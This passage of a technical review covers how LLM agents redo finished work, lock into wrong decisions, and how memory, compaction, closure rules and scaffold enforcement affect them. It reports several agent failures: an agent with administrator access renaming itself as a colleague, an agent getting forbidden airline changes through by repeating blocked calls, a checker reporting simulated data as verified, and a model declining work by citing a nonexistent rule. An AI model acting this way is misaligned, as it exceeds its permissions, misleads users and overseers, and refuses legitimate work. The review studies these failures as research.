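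Rewriting lessons can also damage them. Some systems periodically have a model merge old lessons with new ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that the models grouped unrelated cases and drew overly broad conclusions. In one test, accuracy was 43.2% when the model rewrote its lessons in place, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records with no lessons. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the problems its lessons came from.

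This seems to conflict with Reflexion, where a written lesson raised the score by 8 points more than the raw record did, and with ReasoningBank, which did better than a system that stored whole runs. The results may differ because of how much the lessons had to cover. A Reflexion agent writes about one failure and applies the lesson to the same task. ReasoningBank's lessons cover other tasks, but the system adds new lessons without rewriting old ones.

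### Old notes that look current

A lesson can also be correct when the agent writes it and wrong later. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested how four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters handle this. In a typical case, the prompt contained a calendar entry that placed a meeting in Room B and an outdated note that placed it in Room A. Without the note, the models were right at least 98% of the time.

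| Share of answers that followed the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain note | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Note made to look as current as possible | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The larger models ignored a plain note but were the most easily misled by one that looked recent. Dating the note just one day after the calendar entry sharply increased errors. The larger models also read the dates correctly, and it is reasonable to prefer the newer of two conflicting entries, so the errors are due in large part to the false date. A scaffold could accidentally cause the same problem by rewriting an old lesson and stamping it with today's date, so it should keep the date of the evidence.

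Stating the source and time of each item raised accuracy from 37–49% to 72–95%, and removing the outdated item raised it to 95–100%. Instructing the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. The models were small, and the calendar entry was text in the prompt, not the result of a tool call the model had made. The three smaller models relied more on the same wrong information when it came from a document, so the problem isn't specific to memory.

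### Pruning and checking memories

Storing only successful runs doesn't keep every error out of memory, because a successful run can contain bad steps. Leaving out failures would also have lowered ReasoningBank's score by those 3.2 points. ReasoningBank instead labels each run as a success or failure and draws different kinds of lessons from each. The judge that assigns these labels was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with 70–90% accuracy, the agent's success rate hardly changed, though it was highest with perfect labels. A few wrong lessons could still do serious harm on particular tasks without changing the average much.

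Deletion has to be selective. Reflexion discards its oldest reflections regardless of their value. M-Plan removes repeated and invalid actions from successful runs but keeps failed runs whole, because the details may explain the failure. To deal with errors that have led to other errors, a scaffold would also need to track which lessons depend on others, as a truth maintenance system does for beliefs. If the lesson "never use a cache" were withdrawn, the scaffold would then flag the claim that the report can't be made faster.

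Expiry dates are simple to add, but there is little evidence about them for this purpose. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes a memory system that records each item's source and the reason for any deletion, such as its age or sensitivity. That design is for personal data, and a lesson about software doesn't become false on a schedule. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) gives the example of a note on which file contains a piece of code. The note can stay accurate for years and then become wrong when a programmer moves the code, even though its wording and search ranking stay the same. The paper therefore recommends checking a memory against the current environment just before the agent uses it.

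The lesson about the cache could include the name of the test that exposed the problem. An agent that found the lesson months later would check that the program still caches its totals, make its change and run that test. This takes a little time whenever the lesson comes up, but the agent would keep a lesson that still holds, however old it was.

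## Should finished steps be closed to further work?

Logs and lessons don't prevent the model from redoing finished work. A closure rule limits this by setting conditions for reopening a finished step. In the cache example, the rule could apply from minute 22, once the repaired cache meets both requirements.

A scaffold can apply this kind of rule in four ways. It can mark the step as done, as to-do tools in many products do. It can add an instruction not to redo the step when it comes up again. It can block any attempt to redo it. Or it can remove the step's details from the context and leave only the outcome.

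### Removing the details

A model that can't read the details of finished work has less to distract it and less to second-guess. *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo name a subgoal before it acted. When the model judged that it had met the subgoal, the scaffold replaced the actions and their results with a short summary, which included an assessment of whether the agent had in fact met it. The model could retrieve the details, for example to find out why something had failed.

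Across five sets of simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 21% to 42%, and the context was 35% shorter on average. The gain wasn't universal. In a task about moving objects between rooms, success stayed at 50%. To see which parts mattered, Hu and colleagues compared several versions on a task about changing a car tyre:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full history, no subgoals | 10% |
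| Subgoals, full history | 40% |
| Subgoals, details replaced by the last result only | 30% |
| Subgoals, details replaced by a summary, no way to recall them | 50% |
| Subgoals, details replaced by a summary, recall allowed (HiAgent) | 60% |

Naming subgoals accounted for 30 of the 50 points gained, and hiding the details accounted for the other 20. Hiding the details behind a poor summary was worse than leaving them visible. Every rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests that there were very few tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

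In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) let the model decide what to remove from its context. The model calls one tool to branch off into a subtask and another to return with a short message about the outcome. The scaffold then "folds" the branch by deleting the steps between the two calls from the context. They tested this with Seed-OSS-36B on 150 research questions and 500 software bugs. The folding agent could read about 32,000 tokens at a time, while the comparison agent kept its whole history, up to about 327,000 tokens.

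| Training | Full history: questions, bugs | Folding: questions, bugs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8%, 55.2% | 42.0%, 49.2% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 54.0%, 57.4% | 56.7%, 56.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with penalties for poor folding | not applicable | 62.0%, 58.0% |

Without training, folding made the agent worse. Training with the penalties led it to do lengthy work inside branches and to keep each branch to its own subtask. The trained agent answered 12 more questions than the best full-history agent, but fixed only three more bugs.

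Neither study counts repeated steps, and nothing stops either agent from starting the same subtask again. After training with the penalties, the folding agent made 96.5 tool calls per bug, compared with 55.4 for the trained full-history agent. Sun and colleagues interpret the extra calls as more thorough exploration, but some could repeat work the agent could no longer see.

### Marks, instructions and blocks

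Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested the other three forms on the same tasks and did count repeats. Their agent handles a simulated project, such as buying equipment, for a user who asks for one step at a time. An opening brief lists the steps and their prerequisites.

They represent the project as a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*, σ, α). *V* is the set of steps, and *E* contains the pair (*u*, *v*) if step *v* requires step *u*. The function σ gives each step one of four statuses, and α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered the agent to redo. The first status in this table whose condition holds is the one that applies:

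| Status | Condition | Correct response to a request |
|---|---|---|
| CANCELLED | The user has cancelled the step | Decline |
| DONE | A valid receipt exists | Confirm that it is done, unless the step is in α |
| BLOCKED | Some prerequisite is not DONE | Name what is missing |
| TODO | None of the above | Carry out the step once |

A step is marked DONE only when there is a receipt for it, not when the agent merely claims to have finished. To carry out a step, the agent writes the receipt as one line containing the step's completion code and the request's work order number, such as RC-4808/#W1941. The code identifies the step and appears only in the brief. The number is new for each request, so it shows that the agent is doing the work for this request and not copying an old line.

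Each project lasts 44 turns. Midway through, the user cancels one step and drops a prerequisite from another. The user also sets five traps: two requests for blocked steps, two requests for finished steps under new work order numbers, and a question about the status of the cancelled step. One other request is a genuine order to redo finished work. The agent succeeds only if it makes no errors in the whole project.

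The table gives success rates on ten-step projects, with 128 projects per condition. "Reasoning" means the model reasons in writing before each reply.

| Condition | What the scaffold adds | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Nothing | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | An exact list of statuses at every turn | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | An instruction for the requested step, such as "already DONE. Do not redo it" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
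| Enforcement | The same instruction, plus refusal of any booking that conflicts with the statuses | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The checklist was always accurate, so its failures come from how the model used it. For directives and enforcement, errors could also arise when the agent's own model extracted the graph from the brief or when a separate call matched each request to a step.

Because one error fails the whole project, the differences in success rate look larger than they would if measured per turn. With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B without reasoning handled 91% of turns correctly, and enforcement raised that to 99.9%. The 98% success rate is also weak evidence of the model's ability. A simple program that tried to carry out every request scored 99% under enforcement, because the scaffold refused any action the program shouldn't have taken.

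Directives work only if the model follows them. In 15-step projects, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of the directives not to act, Qwen3-235B followed 95%, and the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all of them. Success also depended on where the directives were placed. When Zhang and colleagues moved them from the user's message to the system prompt (the instructions at the start of the context), Qwen3-235B's success rate on ten-step projects fell from 84% to 39%.

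### Repeating a step marked as done

In one project, the user asks the agent at turn 15 to obtain an insurance certificate for a delivery. The agent does so and records receipt RC-4808/#W1941. At turn 20, the user tells it to sort out the delivery insurance, under the new number #W7375. Under the brief's rules, the agent should perform each step once and only confirm a finished step unless the user orders a redo.

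With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B books the step again. With the checklist, it replies that the step is "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and still books it again. With the directive, it cites the earlier work order and books nothing. It does the same under enforcement, so the scaffold has no repeat booking to block. At turn 37, the user reports a problem with the earlier result and orders a redo, so the agent should then repeat the step.

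To find out why agents make this mistake, Zhang and colleagues took the history up to each of 248 such turns, changed one thing, and had Qwen3-235B respond again. They ran a similar test at 100 turns in a version where the agent carries out steps by calling tools.

| Change at the trap turn | Booked again in text | Called the tool again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 9% |
| Checklist added | 10% | 2% |
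| Directive added | 1% | 0% |
| Agent's earlier receipt rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% | 8% |
| Agent's earlier reply erased | 79% | 13% |

In a separate run, where the model always chose its most likely reply, it repeated 52 finished steps. In 42 of those cases, it never mentioned that the step was finished. It checked the prerequisites, found them complete and went ahead, as if the request were a new order. A checklist records that the step is finished, but the model still has to look this up and apply it. With the directive, the model doesn't have to do either.

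The last row matters for scaffolds that remove finished work from the context. Any summary they leave in its place should at least keep the receipt. Results were even worse when search-based memory replaced the transcript. An agent with only the brief, its last two exchanges and five similar earlier ones completed none of the 128 ten-step projects.

The scoring exaggerates some of the failures because it treats a step as booked when the agent declines the request but quotes the new receipt in its refusal. If such replies count as refusals, the success rates for Qwen3-235B without reasoning become 50% with the transcript, 79% with the checklist, 90% with directives and 98% with enforcement. The checklist then looks much better, and the advantage of enforcement over directives is no longer statistically clear.

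The tool version avoids this ambiguity, because the agent either calls the tool or doesn't. In that version, Qwen3-235B completed 34% of 50 projects with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with directives and 98% with enforcement. The scaffold never had to refuse a call, so the directives probably account for almost all of the gain.

### Self-written ledgers and reasoning

In another condition, the agent kept its own ledger by adding a line to its reply whenever a step's status changed. The scaffold showed it the ledger at every turn, but nobody checked the entries. Qwen3-235B completed 70% of ten-step projects this way, compared with 55% using the accurate checklist. On 15-step projects, the figures were 79% and 59%.

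Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down a status binds the model more strongly than reading one. This would fit Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model sticks to an answer more when it sees the answer as its own. But the ledger's advantage shrinks to two or three percentage points under the more lenient scoring, so much of it may come from how the agent words its refusals. The ledger also didn't prevent every repeat. The agent repeated a step at a trap turn in 46 cases, and in 44 of them its own ledger already listed the step as DONE.

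Reasoning before each reply narrowed the gaps between conditions, mostly by improving the results with the transcript and the checklist. On 15-step projects with many prerequisites, Qwen3-235B with reasoning completed 63% with the transcript, 88% with the checklist, 95% with directives and 93% with enforcement. The difference between directives and enforcement wasn't significant for any project size. Reasoning also introduced an error in which the model sometimes declined a step it should have carried out, citing a "project terminated" clause that didn't exist.

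Reasoning helped much less when the brief didn't tell the agent to perform each step only once. Without that instruction, and with a slightly different schedule of requests, Qwen3-235B with reasoning completed 29% of ten-step projects when working from the transcript. On a single schedule, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning completed 16 of 32 projects without the instruction and all 32 with it. A clearly stated rule may therefore be enough for a capable model that reasons, at least in projects this simple.

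### When enforcement fails

Enforcement works only if the scaffold's statuses are right. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly changing DONE marks and deleting prerequisites during 15-step projects. Success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 changes per project, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5.

A false DONE mark was the most damaging change. The agent failed in all 12 projects where this was the only corruption, usually because it followed the mark and skipped a step it still had to do. A deleted prerequisite caused no failures in the 16 projects where it was the only change. The corruption didn't affect the receipts, and recalculating the statuses from them would have restored the correct decision in 409 of 417 cases, though the researchers calculated this afterwards and didn't rerun the agent.

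Rewording the requests also caused failures. In the main tests, the user's wording closely followed the brief. When another model rephrased the requests, the scaffold matched nearly 98% of them to the right step, but the success rate over 64 projects fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives. It didn't fall significantly with the transcript or the checklist. In most of the mismatches, "the major equipment acquisition" meant placing the main equipment order, but the scaffold matched it to a neighbouring equipment step. The agent could then get a message from the scaffold that the work was already done when it wasn't. The same model interpreted the request correctly when it had only the transcript.

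Sometimes the scaffold blocked a step because it had extracted the graph incorrectly. Across 1,280 projects with enforcement, Qwen3-235B left out 68 steps it should have carried out. The scaffold had wrongly marked 35 of them as blocked, and for 21 of those it rejected a correct receipt from the agent. Typical causes were a missing completion code and a cancelled step that remained on a list of prerequisites. A simple check for such defects flagged every affected project, so a scaffold could switch to directives whenever it finds one.

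A refusal can also mislead the user. The agent learned of a refusal only at the next turn, after the user had seen its reply. With Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused bookings looked like completed work. When the scaffold reported the refusal within the same turn and let the agent rewrite its reply, none of 89 refused bookings looked like completed work, and the success rate didn't change significantly.

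Enforcement can also be too narrow. In the tool version, when the user asked for a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out the prerequisites itself and then the step. Each call was valid when the agent made it, so the scaffold allowed it, even though the user hadn't asked for the prerequisites. Restricting the agent to the requested step raised its success rate from 88% to 96%, but with only 50 projects, the difference could be due to chance.

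### Two other benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also tried enforcement on benchmarks they hadn't designed. In the airline part of τ²-bench, an agent handles customers' bookings under a written policy, but the booking software doesn't check the policy's cancellation rules. Qwen3-235B turned the policy into 16 rules, and the scaffold checked each proposed change against them. Most of these rules concern matters such as who may cancel a flight, not whether a step is finished, so this tests permission in general.

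PM-Bench simulates a week in which the agent has to notice when each of 81 tasks is due. Depending on the task, it must respond to a cue in a story, the time or a hidden signal. The score, from 0 to 1, falls when the agent misses a due task or acts at the wrong time. Finished tasks disappear from the menu, so the agent can't repeat them.

| Condition | Airline, Qwen3-235B | PM-Bench, Qwen3-235B | PM-Bench, Qwen3.6-35B |
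|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 39% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Status shown | 52% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive or warning | 49% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Enforcement | 54% | 0.70 | 0.55 |

On the airline tasks, enforcement clearly raised the success rate compared with adding nothing, but showing the status or giving a warning led to success rates similar to enforcement's. The three differed more in rule violations. The agent made 26 forbidden changes with nothing added, eight with a warning, four with the status shown and none with enforcement. Enforcement made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which broke a rule in only 3.5% of its conversations without it.

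Enforcement did badly on PM-Bench because the scaffold had to judge from the text whether a task was due. When Qwen3.6-35B made that judgement, it recognised only 37% of the due tasks. The scaffold then refused about 22 of the agent's choices per run, although about 17 of those choices were correct. Another version, closer to a closure rule, refused only tasks that its records listed as done or cancelled. It scored 0.72 with Qwen3-235B and 0.66 with Qwen3.6-35B, below the results from only showing the status. The PM-Bench scores are averages of four runs through the same simulated week, so they may not hold for other schedules.

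### Finished steps and design choices

This evidence covers repeated, premature and cancelled steps, but not reversals of design choices, such as removing a cache and putting it back. In the graph, a finished step stays DONE unless the user cancels it, and no status represents work that a later step has undone.

Suppose the graph listed "add a cache" as a step. The agent would finish it at minute 12 and remove the cache by minute 18, but the step would still be marked DONE. The scaffold would block the agent from adding any other cache, even one that clears itself after each sale. If every edit counted as a new step, the scaffold would allow the faulty cache again. To tell the two caches apart, the scaffold would need a decision log that records which version was rejected.

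A rule that closes only successful work would never apply in the original loop, because the program never meets both requirements. The scaffold would also have to close rejected options, such as the cache that is never cleared, until the agent has a new reason to try them.

### What a reopening rule needs

A rule for closing design choices needs to require proof of completion, state the accepted reasons for reopening a choice, and provide a way to appeal. None of these experiments tests such a rule as a whole, but they suggest what each part should include.

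A receipt in Zhang and colleagues' experiment proves that the agent carried out a step, but not that it did the step well. For a program, the proof should be test results attached to a particular version of the files. The tests should cover every requirement, since even the faulty cache met the speed target. A later edit to the same files makes the results out of date. The scaffold can then rerun the tests automatically, and the agent needs to return to the step only if one fails.

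In the experiment, the agent may redo a finished step only if the user explicitly orders it. That rule is too strict for an agent that works alone for hours. Such an agent should also be able to reopen a step when a condition listed under "Reopen if" in its decision log holds, or when it finds evidence against an assumption behind the decision. It should not reopen a step just because it has reread a requirement that it had already met when it closed the step.

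The agent also needs a way to appeal, because the scaffold's record may be wrong. Without one, the scaffold refused 21 correct receipts. But an appeal should require more than repeating the call. In the airline test with warnings, the scaffold blocked a forbidden change the first time but carried it out if the agent repeated the call. The agent repeated nine calls, eight of which broke a rule. In one case, a customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent went ahead as a "goodwill gesture".

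A better appeal would name the new evidence and let the scaffold check it, for example by running a test. If the check is inconclusive, the scaffold could ask the user while the agent works on something else. OpenDev similarly asks the user when an agent keeps repeating a call. The agent should also be able to read the details of the closed step before it appeals, since removing that ability seemed to lower HiAgent's success rate.

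For the finished cache, the rule might look like this:

| Part of the rule | In the cache example |
|---|---|
| Proof of completion | The current version loads in 90 ms and passes all tests, including the one for old totals |
| Grounds for reopening | A "Reopen if" condition in the decision log is met, or an assumption proves false, such as that only sales change the totals |
| Appeal | The agent names a new result, and the scaffold reproduces it |
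| After a successful appeal | The agent may change the cache, and the step closes again once the new version passes every test |

If the agent asked to remove the cache because it had just reread the rule about correct totals, the scaffold would reject the request and show it the passing test. Suppose the agent then noticed that refunds also change the totals, and wrote a test that issues a refund and checks for the new total. The scaffold would run the test, which would fail because the cache still returned the old figure. It would then reopen the step, and the agent could fix the cache by clearing it after refunds too.

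## What happens when the decision an agent holds to is wrong?

The repaired cache in the last example relied on the false assumption that only sales change the totals. The agent caught the error because it happened to think of refunds. If it hadn't, the closure rule would have kept the step closed, and the decision log would have given later agents a reason to leave it alone. This is called lock-in, where an agent continues with a mistaken decision because a record, rule or habit protects it.

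### How a guess becomes a fact

The assumption about sales could easily have started as a guess:

| Stage | What the record contains | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads part of the code | "Only sales seem to change the totals" | One file that changes the totals |
| It writes a plan | "Clear the cache on each sale" | None |
| The scaffold compacts the context | "Totals change only when someone records a sale" | None |
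| The agent adds a monthly email that uses the cached totals | "Email done, uses the cache" | None |

By the last row the word "seem" has disappeared and two features depend on the guess.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) records a similar case. An agent had to identify a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s. The new school had a Latin name and stood in a town whose history went back to the late 19th century. In its second round of searches, the agent added the words "gold rush town", which weren't in the question. By the tenth round, it had found Emmanuel College in Australia, which fits the merger but not the Latin name, because "Emmanuel" is Hebrew.

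At that point the researchers had twelve models summarise the history, and an agent continued from each summary. All twelve summaries treated the gold rush as part of the task. One presented Emmanuel under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that read it submitted a wrong answer after two actions. Several others noted the problem with the name, and most of the agents that read those moved on to a suitably named school in a gold-rush town, although it was a merger of three schools, not two. Only two summaries led to the right answer. Both kept other candidates open, and one of the two agents succeeded by finding a web page that reproduced the question.

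The benchmark has 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three trial runs. When it continued from a summary about a tenth as long as the history, it solved 56.7% on average. Some of the failures would probably have happened without compaction, because the agent could use no more actions than the original successful run. Among the failures, repetition of finished work was 18.2 percentage points higher when the summary left out something critical. Summaries that presented an open hypothesis as settled were more common when the agent stopped too early (56.7%) than when it ran out of actions (46.0%). Poor summaries can therefore cause both self-undoing and lock-in.

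Developers partly encourage this, according to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026). Of 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents, 21 ask for decisions or next steps, so the model has to record its own inferences alongside the facts. Min and Chen had a second model search tool results and the previous summary for the source of 26,881 summary entries. It found no source for 3.4% of the exact identifiers and 67.7% of the open to-dos. A to-do is a plan, so a missing source doesn't make it wrong. But in 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry, and tool results supported only four of those 29 entries.

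In one of these runs, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary shortened this to sending the friend the movie list, so the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

### Wrong goals, wrong beliefs and wrong methods

An agent can hold to three kinds of mistake, and different evidence exposes each:

| Mistake | In the cache example | What exposes it |
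|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The agent speeds up the monthly report, but the user meant the daily one | The user, or the original wording of the request |
| Wrong belief | "Only sales change the totals" | Issuing a refund and looking at the totals |
| Wrong method | The agent knows about refunds but clears the cache only at midnight | A test for old totals |

The movie list was a wrong goal. In 15 of Min and Chen's 29 cases, the summary had changed the meaning of the task, and in another five it had added a made-up deliverable. Only three contradicted a tool result. Comparing the agent's beliefs with its environment would have missed most of these failures, because the environment contains no record of what the user wanted.

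An agent can also know the right thing and not act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small maze. They estimated from the model's internal activity where it believed it was, and from its choices how much it valued each square. If *a* is the action it took and *g*(*a*) the value of the square that action leads to, the gap is

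*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*a*′)] − E[*g*(*a*)]

where E averages over the positions the model considers possible. *R* is zero when the model picks the best action by its own estimates. Reasoning before acting cut the average from 0.467 to 0.268. The estimates are rough, since the values predicted only 45.2% of the model's choices among four moves in new positions. But in three failures the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Correcting the belief of such an agent would change nothing.

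### How early do agents settle?

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of settling across whole runs. They gave Llama-3.1-70B 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and ran each question ten times with some randomness. At each step they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that it computes while processing text. If **h**ᵢ is the hidden state of run *i* at a given step and *n* the number of runs, their measure is the average similarity over all pairs of runs:

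Sim = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ), for *i* < *j*

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and a high value means that the runs have reached similar internal states. Mehta and Datta call this "representational commitment" and reserve "premature commitment" for cases where settling early prevents a useful revision. They don't observe any such revision in their experiments, so they can measure whether runs settle but not whether they settle too soon.

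Questions with more similar hidden states at step 4 had finished runs that varied less in length (*r* = −0.35). The correlation was −0.65 for Qwen2.5-72B and −0.36 for Phi-3-Medium. For Llama on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it reached −0.83 at step 3. With three partial runs per question, a monitor could distinguish stable questions from variable ones fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

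The retrieved text explains much of this, because runs that read the same articles have similar hidden states and behave similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted stability better than the hidden states did (*r* = −0.63), and the correlation between hidden states and stability disappeared once the researchers controlled for that similarity. On hard questions, there was no correlation even before this control (*r* = −0.02, compared with −0.57 on easy ones).

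Similarity also didn't indicate whether an answer was right. It averaged 0.90 on 62 questions that the agent mostly answered correctly and 0.93 on 21 that it mostly got wrong, usually with the same answer. Some of the answers to those 21 may have been correct, because the grouping seems to require a strict match with the reference wording. In a later test with looser matching, the standard agent scored 92.3%, which would be unlikely if it had really got so many questions wrong.

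That later test added an instruction at step 3 to commit to one strategy. Run lengths varied less with the instruction than with filler text of the same length, but not clearly less than with no added text. Accuracy didn't improve (90.8%). Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction in general because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) provides better evidence, from software, that agreement can mislead. Mehta ran four models repeatedly on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time but fixed the bug in only 44% of runs. About 68% of its failed runs, and 80% of Llama 4's, were on bugs where the model submitted a plausible patch in all five attempts and none passed the tests.

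Repeated runs share a model and a prompt, so an ambiguous sentence can mislead all of them in the same way. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent. In that case, five runs that each had a 30% chance of misreading a task would all misread it only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵).

### Evidence the agents didn't use

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces mistakes through 95 failed runs, nearly all from two systems in which several agents with different roles work together. For each run, an annotator recorded where the mistake entered, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded. The mistake typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run.

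| What happened before the failure showed | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Something in the run contradicted the mistake | 68 |
| An agent had the evidence but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |

In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning. None of these responses removed all of the faulty state, and only four removed part of it.

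That last result is less damning than it looks, because the sample includes only failed runs. An agent that fully corrects its only serious mistake will probably succeed, which would exclude its run from the sample. The annotator also had to pick a mistake that contributed to the failure, which ruled out repaired ones. In 11 runs, human labels from an earlier study marked a step before the one the annotator chose, and in most of those runs the agent later repaired the labelled mistake. Agents do sometimes recover, but the study can't show how often.

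The results also call for caution because the annotator was a Claude model, and Wang and colleagues have not checked its labels against human ones. In 55% of the runs from one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the scaffold printed an answer that no agent had written, so a mistaken belief may not have decided the outcome of those runs. Still, the finding that agents had contrary evidence and didn't use it is consistent with the gold-rush case, where most agents settled on a school that didn't fit even though several summaries mentioned the mismatch.

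### Why a new plan may not end a loop

Wang and colleagues noticed that when agents replanned, they usually changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

They describe a run from a simulated software company, separate from the 95, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the chat system as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A loop detector could have interrupted the waiting, but an agent that still believed it had asked Alex would probably have sent a reminder to the same person.

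The cache can produce a less obvious version. Suppose the agent believes that the totals never change while the program runs. It stores them in memory, and the test for outdated totals fails. It replans and tries a file, then a database table, but the same test fails each time. Each edit is new, so a detector that looks for repeated edits or file contents finds none. The agent keeps changing its method only because it never questions its belief about the totals, which makes it seem unable to stick to a decision. A rule against changing methods would make things worse, since it would leave one of the faulty versions in place.

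Going back to an earlier state may not help either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

### Impossible goals in Pokémon

A well-known case is *Gemini Plays Pokémon*, a project in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. The scaffold replaced the record of actions with a summary every 100 turns, condensed those summaries every 1,000 turns, and kept a list of goals in the context.

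In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the model mixed up the versions and spent many hours looking for the TEA. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for false information getting into several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. This can take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the model may pursue impossible goals or repeat useless actions, such as walking in and out of a house to try to make a guard move.

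Every 25 turns, the scaffold had a second copy of Gemini read the context and criticise the play. But this reviewer read the same context as the player, including any false goals, and according to the report, it caused some of the fixations. For a second run, the developer told the model to play as if it had never seen the game. This prevented several mix-ups, though it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge.

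The report gives no count of these episodes, and the model dates from 2025, but *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes the same problem. Its agents kept notes in memory files in a simulated world, and one wrote that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. This is stronger evidence than the Pokémon case because the researchers changed the memory and measured the effect.

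Updating an agent's memory with new observations doesn't always remove an error. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory recorded that it was in a bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The next update corrected the room but kept the false claim about the pot, and a later update got the room wrong again.

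### Do stronger models correct themselves?

Better models probably notice more of their mistakes, and some of the evidence supports this. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents solved 68.5% of tasks when working from Claude Opus 5's summaries and 46.0% when working from the weakest model's. A good summary could also rescue a failing search. After 145 rounds without a promising candidate, GPT-5.6 Sol reread the history, found a relevant article that the agent had never opened, and marked it as unconfirmed. The next agent confirmed it in three actions, whereas the original run had needed another 49.

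But the strongest models also failed in ways that more effort would have fixed. In another search, an agent had 140 actions left to name the person at the end of a chain of clues, which ran through a journalist, an article and a physical therapist. Agents given eleven of the twelve summaries, including those by the four best models, failed early, mostly after 29 to 70 actions. They followed the chain as far as the therapist, then named an author of the first three-author study they found. The original run had looked for independent confirmation and found that the right person wasn't one of those three. The summaries included general advice about reliable sources but didn't mention testing an answer before submitting it.

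*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, as reviewers of code that other models had built on wrong assumptions. Each reviewed 2,180 pieces of work, half of them correct. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct code. One way to combine the two kinds of error is

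*J* = share of wrong work rejected + share of correct work accepted − 1

which is 0 for a reviewer that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. No model exceeded 0.15. The reviewers had limited information, and a wrong assumption about what the user wants may leave no trace in the code, so a more capable model might not do much better without the missing facts.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven frontier models on command-line tasks. Most failures came from mistaken beliefs, typically formed within the first few steps, and these errors often didn't show until the agent could no longer recover. Pakhomov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models, including larger ones, did worse once their context contained their own mistakes.

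None of these studies compares how soon a weaker and a stronger model drop the same bad commitment. They do show that the strongest models of 2026 still need outside checks.

### Checks that expose a bad commitment

For each of the 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues' annotator listed the kinds of check that could have caught the mistake:

| Check | Runs it could have reached | For the cache |
|---|---|---|
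| An independent judge reads the evidence | 70 | A second agent asks what else changes the totals |
| The scaffold fixes the task's terms at the start | 64 | "The report must show current totals" stays in its original wording |
| The agent compares its beliefs with the environment | 41 | It issues a refund and reads the totals |
| A rule stops a run that makes no progress | 38 | Three failures of one test trigger a review |
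| Every stored fact needs a source | 36 | "Only sales change the totals" has none, so it stays a guess |

These are judgements about what might have worked, and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place.

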